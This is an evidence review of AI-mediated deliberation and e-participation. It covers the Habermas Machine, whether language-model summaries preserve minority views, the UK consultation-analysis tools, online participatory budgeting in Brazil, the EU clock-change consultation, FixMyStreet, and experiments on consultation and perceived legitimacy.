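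About five participants each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants then rank a handful of statements selected by this process and write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the group ranks again.

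Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

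Group members also moved closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after a session with the machine. It did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests the mediation, rather than exposure to other views, caused the increase.

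Tessler and colleagues then checked whether the machine's statements simply reflected the majority view. They used software that places a text on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing to estimate how much weight each statement gave to the minority. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Participants' own opinions tended to shift towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

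The results held up in a virtual assembly of 200 people who mirrored the UK population, although it met for only three hours and heard no experts. The machine does not check facts, so a badly informed group can get a badly informed statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, a 2024 Communications of the ACM blog post, argued that AI should instead support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private exchanges with a machine may lose the relationships people build in person.

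The number of participants is a bigger obstacle for public consultation. Tessler and colleagues think the method could work for hundreds of people, but they tested it on groups of about five. In a group that small, everyone can compare the statement with what they wrote and complain.

Designers also have to decide what the system should optimize for. The Habermas Machine is designed to find the statement that would do best in a ranked election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained a model with a prompt that tells it to label each opinion and follow the majority. Under that prompt's rules for ties, if five people out of ten agree, three disagree and two are unclear, the "consensus" is to disagree. A participant who read only the finished paragraph would not know that this rule had decided the outcome.

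### Do machine summaries keep minority views?

The largest test, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), gathered 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, had other people rate summaries written by language models, and trained a small scoring model on those ratings. It then used the scoring model to score summaries written by 18 models. Summary quality improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

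For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether most Americans would disagree with them. Every model was worse at representing the writers who said yes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was about 0.02 for the AI question and up to 0.08 for tariffs. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap almost vanished.

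They also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions worse too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Fewer than a tenth of the people in the two minorities belonged to both. The summaries tended to represent people worse if they felt alone but wrote fairly ordinary things, or if they wrote odd things without feeling alone.

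The scoring model is a weak point because its marks correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48), though better than any general-purpose model's did. If it tends to give hesitant or eccentric opinions low marks whatever the summary contains, that bias would produce much the same pattern. The finding is plausible, but the exact size of the gap is not reliable.

According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), larger models cover minority opinions better when asked to count how common each view is before writing a summary. This works less consistently in smaller models, which may struggle with the counting.

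British officials have tested a narrower task on real consultations. The Incubator for AI's tool, Consult, proposes themes, lets officials edit them, and then tags every response. The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, works similarly. Both teams report an F1 score, which combines the share of correct themes the tool found with the share of its chosen themes that were correct. A perfect match scores 1, while a response scores 0.67 if a reviewer tags it with two themes and the tool finds only one of them.

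| Test | Could reviewers see the tool's answer? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability and health benefits | Yes | 0.816 |
| CAT, past consultations | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The Scottish figure comes from the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, which also found that Consult and the expert reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. In the benefits consultation, Consult agreed with a reviewer more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.710).

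That comparison overstates how well Consult performs, however, because the reviewers started from its answer and changed it only if they disagreed. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. The effect may be large, since CAT scored far higher when people corrected its work than when they had tagged the responses without seeing it. The two CAT tests used different questions, so the way people reviewed may not account for the whole difference.

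The blind test is more informative, and 0.75 is still respectable for a task on which people often disagree. But human researchers had supplied the list of themes in that test. When CAT wrote its own list, it found about three-quarters of the themes that people had found. Errors in writing the list add to errors in applying it. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which models did both, and the best score was 0.45.

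In the benefits evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 theme tags and removed 6,498, so Consult was more likely to miss a theme than to add a wrong one. It did equally well on responses from people with and without a disability. It did worse at first on responses from an organised campaign, scoring 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers who scored about 0.48 against each other. A second round with a single reviewer gave about 0.86, a jump large enough to cast doubt on both rounds' figures.

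### The compression objection

The case for machine synthesis starts with the limits of most consultations without it. Enríquez and colleagues describe a choice between meaningful deliberation for a few, in assemblies of 50 to 200 people, and superficial participation for many. Software can process each extra submission at almost no cost. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. CAT also processes every response, whereas people might have read only a sample. The UK government has announced that officials will use Consult on major consultations without checking every response, though they will still review the themes.

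The main objection comes from the political scientist Beth Simone Noveck, who argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026) that summarising is never neutral, because whoever or whatever compresses the input determines what an institution learns. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them warn that it will harm a particular immigrant neighbourhood. The summary files their warning under "community impact", so officials never learn which community. Weinberg adds that summaries tend to smooth over disagreement and, when people write in several languages, to adopt the majority language's framing of the issue.

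Those 200 people are 2 per cent of the total. When the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult changed the ranking of themes, it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, reasoning that rare themes matter less to the overall picture. That is sensible for finding out what most respondents said, but officials cannot use the reassuring result on rankings to judge how Consult handles a warning like this one.

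An official with a list of themes might lose the warning too. A random sample of 150 comments would contain about three from the 200, and a tired analyst could easily file them under the same vague heading. Weinberg's proposed standard therefore makes sense: organisers should use a tool only if it preserves dissenting and rare contributions at least as well as people do. The Habermas Machine's outside raters made roughly this comparison, though only for small groups, and found no difference. The test of 18 models had no human summaries for comparison.

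CAT partly addresses the problem by listing rare themes separately. Noveck wants people to be able to trace summaries back to the original words, and to contest summaries of their own views. Tracing may help less than hoped, because readers have to choose to check the original words. In *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used an AI system to study two bills. The citations made the system's answers look well grounded but rarely led anyone to check the source.

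The people who wrote the comments have a stronger reason to check. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software categorised their comments and letting them flag mistakes. The 200 residents could then object that they had not said "community impact", much as dissenters in the Habermas Machine's groups criticised the first draft.

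## Does going online bring in more people, and different people?

Even an accurate summary of 50,000 comments describes only the views of the people who sent them. Advocates of e-participation often say that moving online widens that group, by which they can mean that more people take part, that participants more closely resemble the population, or that people who take part once keep doing so. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a website that doubled participation by attracting graduates with spare time would bring in more people but make participation less equal.

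Reviews published in 2025 do not settle these questions. Ietto and Ullrich (2025), in *E-participation initiatives for local government services*, examined 47 empirical studies of municipal projects. They report a lack of robust evidence that such platforms are effective and describe long-term uptake as limited. The studies relied heavily on surveys, interviews, and counts of ideas or comments. Researchers usually judged whether a project ran well by asking either residents or officials, and asked both in only three cases. These answers can show that people liked a platform, but not what they would have done without it.

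Faganello, Luciano and Pereira (2025), in *What do we know about E-participation at the Local Level?*, see e-participation as an opportunity to make local democracy more inclusive, which is not the same as a measured effect. They list digital devices, infrastructure and institutional resistance among the obstacles. Boudebouz, Carvalho and Tavares (2025), in *E-Participation for Community Empowerment*, ask how projects define empowerment. Until researchers agree on a definition, they can hardly compare how much empowerment each platform produces.

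The clearest way to measure the effect of an online option would be to offer it in randomly chosen districts and withhold it in others. Even the better-known studies, from Brazil, Massachusetts and Britain, lack this kind of comparison, and each relies on a substitute.

### A budget vote in Brazil

Rio Grande do Sul is a state in southern Brazil whose capital, Porto Alegre, introduced participatory budgeting in 1989. The state's June 2014 participatory budgeting vote was the largest in the world. Each of 28 regions had its own ballot of 10 to 20 projects, such as hospitals, roads or police equipment, and voters could choose up to four. They could vote online or in person, using the same ballot. About 1.3 million people voted, 15.2 per cent of those old enough to vote, and about 256,000 of them did so online.

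For *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?*, Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg (2017) invited every online voter to take a survey straight after voting. Of those who answered, 68.7 per cent said they would not have voted without the online option. If that holds for all online voters, the website added about 176,000 voters, an increase of 15 per cent, but raised turnout by only two percentage points, from 13.2 to 15.2 per cent.

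The estimate is rough because only 13 per cent of online voters took the survey, and they had to guess what they would have done in a hypothetical situation. Mellon and colleagues expect people to exaggerate their willingness to vote, in which case the true effect would be larger. For the 2012 vote, *Effects of the internet on participation* (Spada, Mellon and colleagues, 2016) puts the increase at about 8 per cent. This means eight extra voters for every hundred, not a rise in turnout of eight percentage points, which would be implausible because only 3 per cent of people of voting age voted online even in 2014.

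Online voting does not always raise turnout. Mellon and colleagues report that some earlier studies found small effects and others found none. For instance, turnout did not change when the Swiss cantons of Geneva and Zurich introduced online voting. Swiss voters could already vote by post, so voting online probably saved them little effort.

In Brazil, online voters were more likely to be male, under 30 and university-educated, and to use the internet every day. Education made a particularly large difference. Other things being equal, a voter with a postgraduate degree was 39 percentage points more likely to vote online than one with no formal schooling. Mellon and colleagues conclude that online voting gives privileged groups more representation than offline voting does.

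On the last day of voting, the team ran an automated telephone poll to check its other surveys. The poll complicates that conclusion because it also reached people who had not voted. The column for all voters below weights the online and offline figures by how many people voted by each method.

| Share of each group | Offline voters | Online voters | All voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
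| University degree | 14% | 25% | 16% | 18% |
| Lowest income band | 26% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Women | 56% | 47% | 54% | 50% |
| Under 30 | 25% | 28% | 26% | 33% |
| Online every day | 43% | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Offline voters were poorer and less educated than non-voters, who made up 85 per cent of the voting-age population. Adding the online voters therefore brought voters as a whole slightly closer to non-voters in income and education. Organisers held the offline vote in busy places such as health centres and shopping centres, where poll workers approached passers-by, and this probably reached many people who would never have visited the website.

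The poll is weak evidence by itself, because only about 2 per cent of the calls led to a completed survey and 163 online voters started one. But every row of the table shows a shift in the same direction. Whether that shift is welcome depends on what the vote is for. Someone who values participatory budgeting because it gives poor people extra weight might prefer the offline electorate.

### Different voters, similar choices

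Online and offline voters chose nearly the same projects, whatever their backgrounds. Mellon and colleagues compared the votes using the official count, so the result does not depend on survey answers. Across 440 projects, a project's share of the offline vote accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in its share of the online vote.

The ballots included 44 projects that clearly redistributed to the poor, such as low-income housing, which better-off voters might care less about. These projects' online share was only 0.14 percentage points lower than their offline share would predict, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

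A strong correlation does not rule out a different winner in a close race, but online voters were too few to overturn many results. They cast about a fifth of the votes, so a project ten points more popular online than offline would have gained only about two points overall.

Mellon and colleagues find lack of information the most plausible of several reasons why such different people chose alike. In one survey, 78 per cent of non-voters had not heard of the budget vote, and many online voters complained that the organisers had publicised it badly. Voters had no party labels to guide them and seem to have relied on the layout of the ballot. Moving a project from first to twentieth place lowered its support by about 1.5 percentage points, and every extra 100 characters of description raised it by roughly one point.

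If this explanation is right, the agreement partly reflects how little either group knew about the projects. Public meetings had also chosen the proposals on the ballot, and may have excluded those most likely to divide people. Online and offline participants might differ much more on a question where they already held firm and opposing views. Mellon and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary elections, where parties and campaigns tell voters which side they are on.

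### Public meetings on video

Moving public meetings online ought to remove a much bigger obstacle than moving budget votes online. Voting on a budget can take a few minutes, while speaking at a meeting can take a whole evening, plus travel and perhaps childcare.

In *Still Muted*, Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) tested this in Massachusetts, where planning and zoning boards hold public meetings on most proposals to build more than one home. Many towns there record the name and address of everyone who speaks. Members of the same team had already used these records to study in-person meetings in 97 cities and towns. When meetings moved to video calls because of COVID-19, the researchers repeated the exercise, matching 798 people who commented between March and September 2020 to the voter file and property records.

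The people who spoke online were much like those who had spoken in person. They were 13 percentage points more likely than registered voters in the same places to be white, 22 points more likely to be over 50, and 25 points more likely to own their homes. Einstein and colleagues call these gaps "remarkably similar" to those at in-person meetings. Opinions were similar too. Among online participants, 13 per cent supported new housing and 61 per cent opposed it, while 14 per cent of in-person participants supported it. In 14 of the 36 towns the researchers plotted, nobody spoke in favour of a proposal.

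The pandemic makes this a poor test of the video format alone. It hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents especially hard, and they may have had less time than usual for zoning board meetings. Protests over racial injustice that summer may have had the opposite effect by drawing more of them into local politics. Campaign groups also had only a few months to learn how to recruit speakers for the new meetings. The comparison leaves out residents who are not registered to vote, because the researchers could match only people on the voter file.

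Still, the result counts against the idea that inconvenience is the main reason some groups stay away. Einstein and colleagues suspect that interest in the proceedings, and a sense that speaking up will achieve something, matter more. They expect other practical fixes, such as a new time or venue, to disappoint too unless somebody also mobilises the missing residents. They make a partial exception for shorter meetings, since moving a long meeting online does not reduce the time it takes.

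Attendance may rise even if the mix of speakers stays the same. *Open Budgetary Meetings Amid a Pandemic* surveyed officials in 95 Connecticut municipalities about the period when emergency rules changed how they met. A majority reported the same or more participation in budget deliberations, and about a quarter reported less. "The same or more" combines no change with an increase. The officials also reported how many people took part but not who they were, so any additional participants could have been older homeowners like those who came before.

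Permanent platforms such as Decidim, Consul or Better Reykjavik, the Icelandic capital's ideas site, are harder to assess in this way. User accounts show what people proposed or supported, but not necessarily their education, income or housing, so the number of registered users reveals little about who they are. To find out, a city would have to survey them, as in Brazil, or match them to a public register, as in Massachusetts. Some cities evidently suspect that certain groups are missing, because Ietto and Ullrich found a few projects that set out to recruit young people or women.

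### 4.6 million answers about the clocks

An online consultation that draws enough responses can seem to represent the public. In the summer of 2018, the European Commission asked online whether the EU should stop changing its clocks twice a year. It received about 4.6 million valid answers in six weeks, more than in any of its previous consultations, and 84 per cent favoured stopping.

Germany had about 16 per cent of the EU's population, but 70 per cent of the answers to the European Commission's consultation on summertime arrangements came from there. The Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements Report of Results* (2018) shows that almost 4 per cent of Germans replied, close to 3 per cent of Austrians and close to 2 per cent of Luxembourgers. In every other EU country the figure was below 1 per cent.

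Germany's dominance is the easier problem to correct. An analyst could weight each country by its population, and abolition would still win comfortably. A majority of respondents favoured it in every country except Greece and Cyprus, and at least 90% did in Finland, Poland, Spain, Lithuania and Hungary.

Weighting by country does not correct for self-selection within each country. Suppose opinion is evenly split, but 5 per cent of the people who want to abolish clock changes reply, compared with 1 per cent of those who want to keep them. Abolition then gets 83 per cent of the answers, whether 6,000 people reply or 6 million, because extra answers reduce random error but not this bias. A random sample of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would be a far better guide.

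The consultation can't show how large the bias was, and most Europeans may well have wanted to stop changing the clocks. But the people who replied seem to have cared a good deal. More than 90 per cent rated the importance of getting their preferred option at 7 or higher out of 10, which seems very unlikely for the general public.

The Commission's report warned that public consultations are not statistically representative and that web-based ones favour the views of people who choose to respond. The Commission had removed repeat answers from the same email address and checked for copied answers from organised campaigns, finding none in the questionnaire responses. But even when every response is genuine, a consultation with millions of participants can misjudge public opinion, and so can any open call for comments on AI policy.

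The Commission proposed abolishing the clock changes in September 2018, less than a month after the consultation closed, but national governments in the Council of the EU also had to agree. EconoTimes' *EU Clock Changes Continue as Council Has Yet to Agree on a Position* (2026) reported in late October that the Council still had no position and no timetable for reaching one. That month Seán Kelly, an Irish member of the European Parliament, wrote to European leaders urging them to break the eight-year deadlock (Flynn, 2026, *Kelly again urges EU to act on clock change stalemate*). The clocks went back on 25 October. Three weeks later, governments still disagreed, the EU's transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, was still pressing for abolition, and supporters were now hoping for 2027 (Gaveas, 2026, *Ο Τζιτζικώστας επιμένει στην κατάργηση αλλαγής της ώρας*).

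Respondents also disagreed about which time to keep once the clock changes ended, which the headline figure of 84 per cent did not show and which may have contributed to the deadlock. Permanent summer time was the choice of 56 per cent, and permanent winter time of 36 per cent. Among Portuguese respondents, 79 per cent favoured summer time, while 48 per cent of Finnish respondents preferred winter time.

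### Who comes back

The most detailed evidence on whether people participate more than once comes from FixMyStreet, a British website where people report potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems. The charity mySociety launched it in 2007. The site forwards each report to the local council and displays it publicly, and either the council or any user can later mark the problem as fixed.

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017), in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people submitted between 2007 and 2013. The median user sent one report, and the most active sent 2,108, all of which were genuine according to mySociety.

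Sjoberg and colleagues examined whether people were more likely to submit a second report if their first one had succeeded. Among users whose first problem was fixed, 24.1 per cent reported another, compared with 13.6 per cent of the rest. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the repair, because the people who reported the problems also marked about 80 per cent of the fixes themselves, and someone who returns to the site to update an old report is already more engaged than most.

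The researchers therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first report as fixed. They compared users whose problem somebody else had marked as fixed within 35 days with users whose problem nobody had marked as fixed by then. To ensure the fix came before the second report, they counted only reports made after day 35 and within a year of the first. They also adjusted for the date, the council and whether the user had attached a photo, which they took as a sign of commitment. Of the users with a fix, 18.2 per cent reported again, against 11.6 per cent of those without one. The gap is 6.6 percentage points, or a relative increase of 57 per cent.

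This evidence is suggestive, and Sjoberg and colleagues say they cannot estimate causal effects. People who write clear, polite reports may get faster repairs and also be more inclined to write again. Others may report minor problems that are common and easy to fix, though the result barely changed when the researchers adjusted for 187 detailed categories of problem. The measure is also imprecise. It records that another person, possibly a neighbour, marked the problem as fixed, but nobody checked the street to confirm it. A reply from an official without a repair does not count.

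Getting a first problem fixed also had only a small effect on the total number of reports a user went on to make over the year. Attaching a photo to the first report predicted that total better, which suggests that the most persistent users were keen from the start. More than four-fifths of users did not return even after a fix, although some presumably had nothing else to report.

Even so, there is a good reason to think that responsiveness can matter more than the design of a website. Sjoberg and colleagues describe the decision to take part with a simple formula:

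R = P × B − C

R is the reward from taking part, P is the probability that it achieves something, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the time and effort required. Better design mostly lowers C. A responsive council raises P, and users learn about P from what happened last time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a report takes five minutes and a mended pothole is worth an hour of the user's time. If the council fixes 5 per cent of reported problems, the expected benefit is three minutes, so reporting is not worthwhile. A redesign that halves the reporting time makes it just worthwhile, with a gain of half a minute. If the council instead fixes 20 per cent of problems and a report still takes five minutes, the expected benefit rises to twelve minutes and the user gains seven. No redesign alone could match that, because even if reporting took no time, the user would gain only three minutes.

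How much it helps to make participation easier, compared with giving people a better response, depends on how much effort taking part already requires. In Brazil the alternative to the website was a trip to a polling place, and the online option appears to have brought in many people who would not have made the trip. When taking part already needs only a few minutes and a phone, there is little effort left to remove. No one has yet compared the effects of platform design and the response people get by varying both in the same study.

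Many platforms offer their users much less than FixMyStreet did, where somebody eventually marked about 40 per cent of problems as fixed. Ietto and Ullrich cite a study of petitions in which only 25 initiatives, or 0.26 per cent, received any solution. A lower rate is to be expected, because a petition usually asks for more than a repaired streetlight. But officials often do not even reply, which takes far less effort than agreeing. In an online forum from the same review, eight managers wrote 54 comments in 15 months, about 1.4 per cent of the total. A resident who posted there and heard nothing would have learned that P was low, which an easier sign-up page would not have changed.

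## Does being consulted make people more willing to accept a decision?

A resident who posts on a council forum and gets no reply may never post again. It is harder to say whether she will also resent the council's eventual decision, or whether neighbours who never visited the forum will think better of the decision because the council consulted people. Both questions concern perceived legitimacy, which researchers usually measure by asking people how fair a procedure was and how willing they are to accept the result. The neighbours tend to matter more because they outnumber the participants. Even in Rio Grande do Sul's record budget vote, 85 per cent of the voting-age population did not take part.

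### Separating the process from the result

People tend to judge a decision-making process more favourably when they get the outcome they want. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports two survey experiments in which respondents who got their preferred outcome considered the decision much more acceptable than those who had preferred another. Simply comparing decisions made with and without consultation is therefore unreliable.

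Suppose people who like a decision rate the procedure 7 out of 10 and people who dislike it rate the procedure 4, whatever the procedure was. If 70 per cent of residents like a plan that the council consulted on, its procedure scores 6.1 on average. If 40 per cent like a plan that the council drew up alone, that procedure scores 5.2. A researcher who compared the two would credit consultation with raising the rating by 0.9 points, although at most it produced a more popular plan.

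Experimenters get round this by varying the process and the outcome separately. They ask respondents what they prefer, then describe a decision, choosing at random who makes it and which way it goes. They can then measure the effect of the process by comparing losers, the respondents who didn't get the decision they preferred, across different processes, and the effect of the outcome by comparing winners with losers under the same process.

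In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) brought together twelve such experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 people in total. In the Dutch experiments, respondents watched a short cartoon about a decision in their own municipality, such as whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees. The council either decided alone or followed the majority preference of a forum of 40 residents chosen by lot. In a Swedish experiment about religious symbols in schools, either expert administrators, local politicians or voters in a referendum made the decision. People rated the participatory process as fairer in all twelve experiments, even when they disliked the outcome. The paper's appendix gives the effects of process and outcome on a fairness scale from 0 to 1. Half of the experiments appear below.

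| Experiment | People | Gain from participation | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee centre (Netherlands) | 796 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Extra police or extra social workers (Netherlands) | 760 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Cuts to police or to social workers (Netherlands) | 915 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| School classes, first field experiment (Sweden) | 603 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| School classes, second field experiment (Sweden) | 214 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
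| National sample (Sweden) | 1,001 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Winning had a larger effect than participation in eight of the twelve samples and a smaller effect in three, with one tie. In the national Swedish sample, losers gained 0.20 from participation and winners 0.06, perhaps because winners were fairly content even without it. In most of the other samples, the difference between winners' and losers' gains was too small to distinguish from zero.

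The design probably overstates how much consultation increases acceptance, for two reasons. The Dutch forum and the Swedish referendum decided the outcome, whereas a body that consults the public still makes the decision itself. The Dutch films also told everyone that some residents were calling for a citizens' forum, and the comparison group then learned that the municipality had decided not to hold one. That group was judging a refusal, whereas most people don't know when a council could have consulted them and didn't.

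### When people take part themselves

In the two field experiments in the table, researchers gave Swedish school classes the equivalent of about $290 each, which every class had to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The researchers randomly assigned how each class decided. The stakes were small, but the decision affected the pupils. Participation raised perceived fairness by 0.15 in one experiment and 0.27 in the other, compared with 0.07 to 0.24 in the ten fictional cases.

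*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment with much higher stakes. Under an Indonesian government programme, each village proposed two projects for funding, such as a road or a water supply. The whole village chose one, and its women chose the other. Villages normally chose them at meetings of about 48 people, most of them officials and representatives. Olken randomly assigned 17 of 49 villages to hold a direct vote instead, with the list of options drawn up in a similar way. On average, 807 people voted, or 79 per cent of those eligible.

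Voting did not change what kind of project the whole village chose, but villagers were much more satisfied with the choice. The share who said the projects fitted their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who expected to benefit rose by 18. Voting moved some projects to another part of the village, but the increase in satisfaction remained after Olken adjusted for this and for how well each project matched people's stated preferences.

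Men could not vote on the women's project. Direct voting raised women's rating of that project's fairness by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and men's by only 0.01. For the project on which everyone voted, the gains were 0.12 for women and 0.09 for men. This suggests that people respond more to voting themselves than to living in a village that holds a vote. The evidence is only suggestive, because Olken interviewed about five people per village and voting also changed the women's choices.

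The extra goodwill did not detectably raise approval of the village head or of Indonesia's president. Olken also collected all the answers before anyone knew which projects would receive money, so the villagers were judging proposals. Only about a quarter of the projects were eventually funded, and some villagers may have felt differently after theirs was turned down.

### When people only hear about it

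A citizens' assembly, a type of group researchers call a "minipublic", has at most a few hundred members, so it can affect public acceptance only through people who read or hear about it. According to *How minipublics can help democracy*, by Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, outsiders support an assembly and its conclusions more when they see its members as people like themselves.

Governments can usually reject an assembly's advice, and two experiments tested how people outside the assembly react when that happens. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, showed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, invented newspaper articles about €10 million of extra transport spending. In some versions, 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without an assembly.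 The researchers drew the measures at random from eight that respondents had already ranked, so they could check whether people were reacting to the process or to the measures.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should introduce a universal basic income of €200 a week. Every respondent then read that the final decision had gone against their view. Some read that an assembly had recommended that decision. Others read that an assembly had agreed with them, but parliament or a referendum had overruled it. The rest read that no assembly had been involved.

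The table gives both sets of results as percentages of the length of the scale, to make them comparable. Each figure is the change relative to a decision without an assembly.

| What happened to the advice | Flanders: fairness | Flanders: acceptance | Ireland: fairness | Ireland: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in full | +10.7 | +7.5 | +9.6 | +5.8 |
| Rejected | −10.7 | −8.8 | +4.5 | +1.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |

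The two experiments' results agree closely for cases where the authorities follow the advice. The Irish result is more striking because respondents who disagreed with both the assembly and the final decision still rated the process as fairer than did respondents who agreed with the assembly but not with the final decision.

Findings from Flanders and Ireland differ on the effect of rejecting advice. In Flanders, ignoring an assembly was worse than never convening one. It also lowered trust in the Flemish government by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas adopting the advice in full did not detectably raise general trust. Adopting one measure out of two seemed to do modest harm as well, although Van Dijk and Lefevere treat that result as exploratory. In Ireland, rejection removed most of the benefit but did no harm.

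The difference may come from what the comparison groups were told. In the Irish study, Germann and colleagues told everyone that the decision could go to an assembly first, so people in the comparison group knew that the authorities had passed up the chance. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about assemblies. Irish people had also seen governments adopt some assembly recommendations and shelve others, and may not have expected a promise. The Irish sample contained only losers, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because acceptance in Flanders seemed to drop more among people who disliked the adopted measures. A sample of losers should therefore have shown more harm.

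The Flemish comparison is the relevant one for an organisation that has never mentioned consultation. If its acceptance figures are taken at face value, and the organisation adopts either all of the advice or none of it, the organisation would need to follow the advice about 54 per cent of the time for average acceptance to match what it would get without consulting. Once people already expect a consultation, the Irish comparison is closer to the organisation's choice, and holding one looks safer.

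Van Dijk and Lefevere attribute the backfire to expectations, because a government that asks for people's views seems to promise that it will listen. They cite a laboratory game by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse in which a decision-maker kept $17 of $20 and gave the other player $3. Players who had been able to speak before the decision rated the decision-maker as less fair than did players who had said nothing, even though both groups received $3.

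People have to hear about an assembly for it to have either the benefit or the harm. Ireland is unusual because about two-thirds of its voters had heard of the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly, and about half could describe its main features. If only one person in ten hears of an exercise, a gain of 9.6 per cent among those people averages about 1 per cent across the population.

The gains are also uneven. In Ireland, they came from people with little trust in politicians, while an assembly made no difference to people with high trust, even when the authorities followed its advice. This is encouraging for a government that wants to reach disaffected people. But a referendum raised perceived fairness by more than an assembly did (about 15 per cent of the scale), which fits the evidence from the Indonesian villages that people particularly value having a vote themselves.

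### Who else had a say

Most consultations on regulation attract organised interests as well as individuals. Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, tested how the mix of participants affects people's reactions. They told 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders about a fictional EU rule that would ban conventional plastic from food packaging, and varied who had been consulted. The table shows how acceptable people found the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

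| Who took part | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who answered an open online consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens saw no difference between consulting only business and consulting nobody. They preferred a balanced committee to an online consultation open to all, although Beyers and Arras had expected the open consultation to rank first. Company leaders also ranked the balanced committee highest, but there were fewer than 50 of them per version, and its lead over the open consultation could easily be due to chance. Citizens may have preferred the committee because they could see that both sides sat on it, whereas they could not tell who had replied to an open consultation. Earlier work in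 China by Bernauer and colleagues, which Beyers and Arras review, also found that people thought worse of climate policymaking when only business took part.

None of the five procedures changed what people thought of the packaging rule. Beyers and Arras point out that people who accepted the procedure were also more likely to accept the rule, especially on the political right, and suggest that consultation may work indirectly by making the procedure more acceptable. Their own figures are evidence against this. Among citizens, each additional 0.1 of procedure acceptance was associated with about 0.05 more acceptance of the rule. If accepting the procedure caused people to accept the rule, the balanced committee should have raised acceptance of the rule by nearly 0.09, but the measured effect was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02. Unless something else cancelled the effect out, the correlation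 mostly reflects people who approved of the procedure because they liked the rule.

This result seems to conflict with those from Flanders and Ireland, where assemblies did affect acceptance of the decision. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Beyers and Arras asked what people thought of the rule, whether it was fair and how acceptable they found it given its costs. The other two studies asked how willing people were to accept the decision. A person can think a rule is a mistake and still be willing to live with it, and fair procedures are supposed to produce this attitude. Most citizens also liked the packaging rule, so there were few opponents to win over.

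### From vignettes to real decisions

A survey vignette, a short fictional account like those above, gives every respondent the relevant facts in a few paragraphs. Yet minutes after reading one, 22 per cent of the Irish respondents could not correctly say whether an assembly had taken part, and 40 per cent got the final decision wrong. The findings held among those who remembered everything, but people who only glance at a news story will presumably remember even less.

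Real decisions also take months or years, during which opponents or newspapers can attack an assembly's members as unrepresentative or its experts as biased. The vignettes include no such attacks, and the experiments measure attitudes straight away, so they cannot show whether the effects last. The single rejection that Germann and colleagues tested did no harm, but a series of them might. They note that no study had tested what happens when a government ignores one assembly after another.

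The field experiments in Indonesia and Sweden make it less likely that these effects occur only in hypothetical scenarios. But the people they studied took part in the decisions themselves. The evidence here on how people react when they hear that others were consulted in an advisory role comes only from vignettes. None of these experiments involved a company making the decision, and none concerned AI.

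### Acceptance without power

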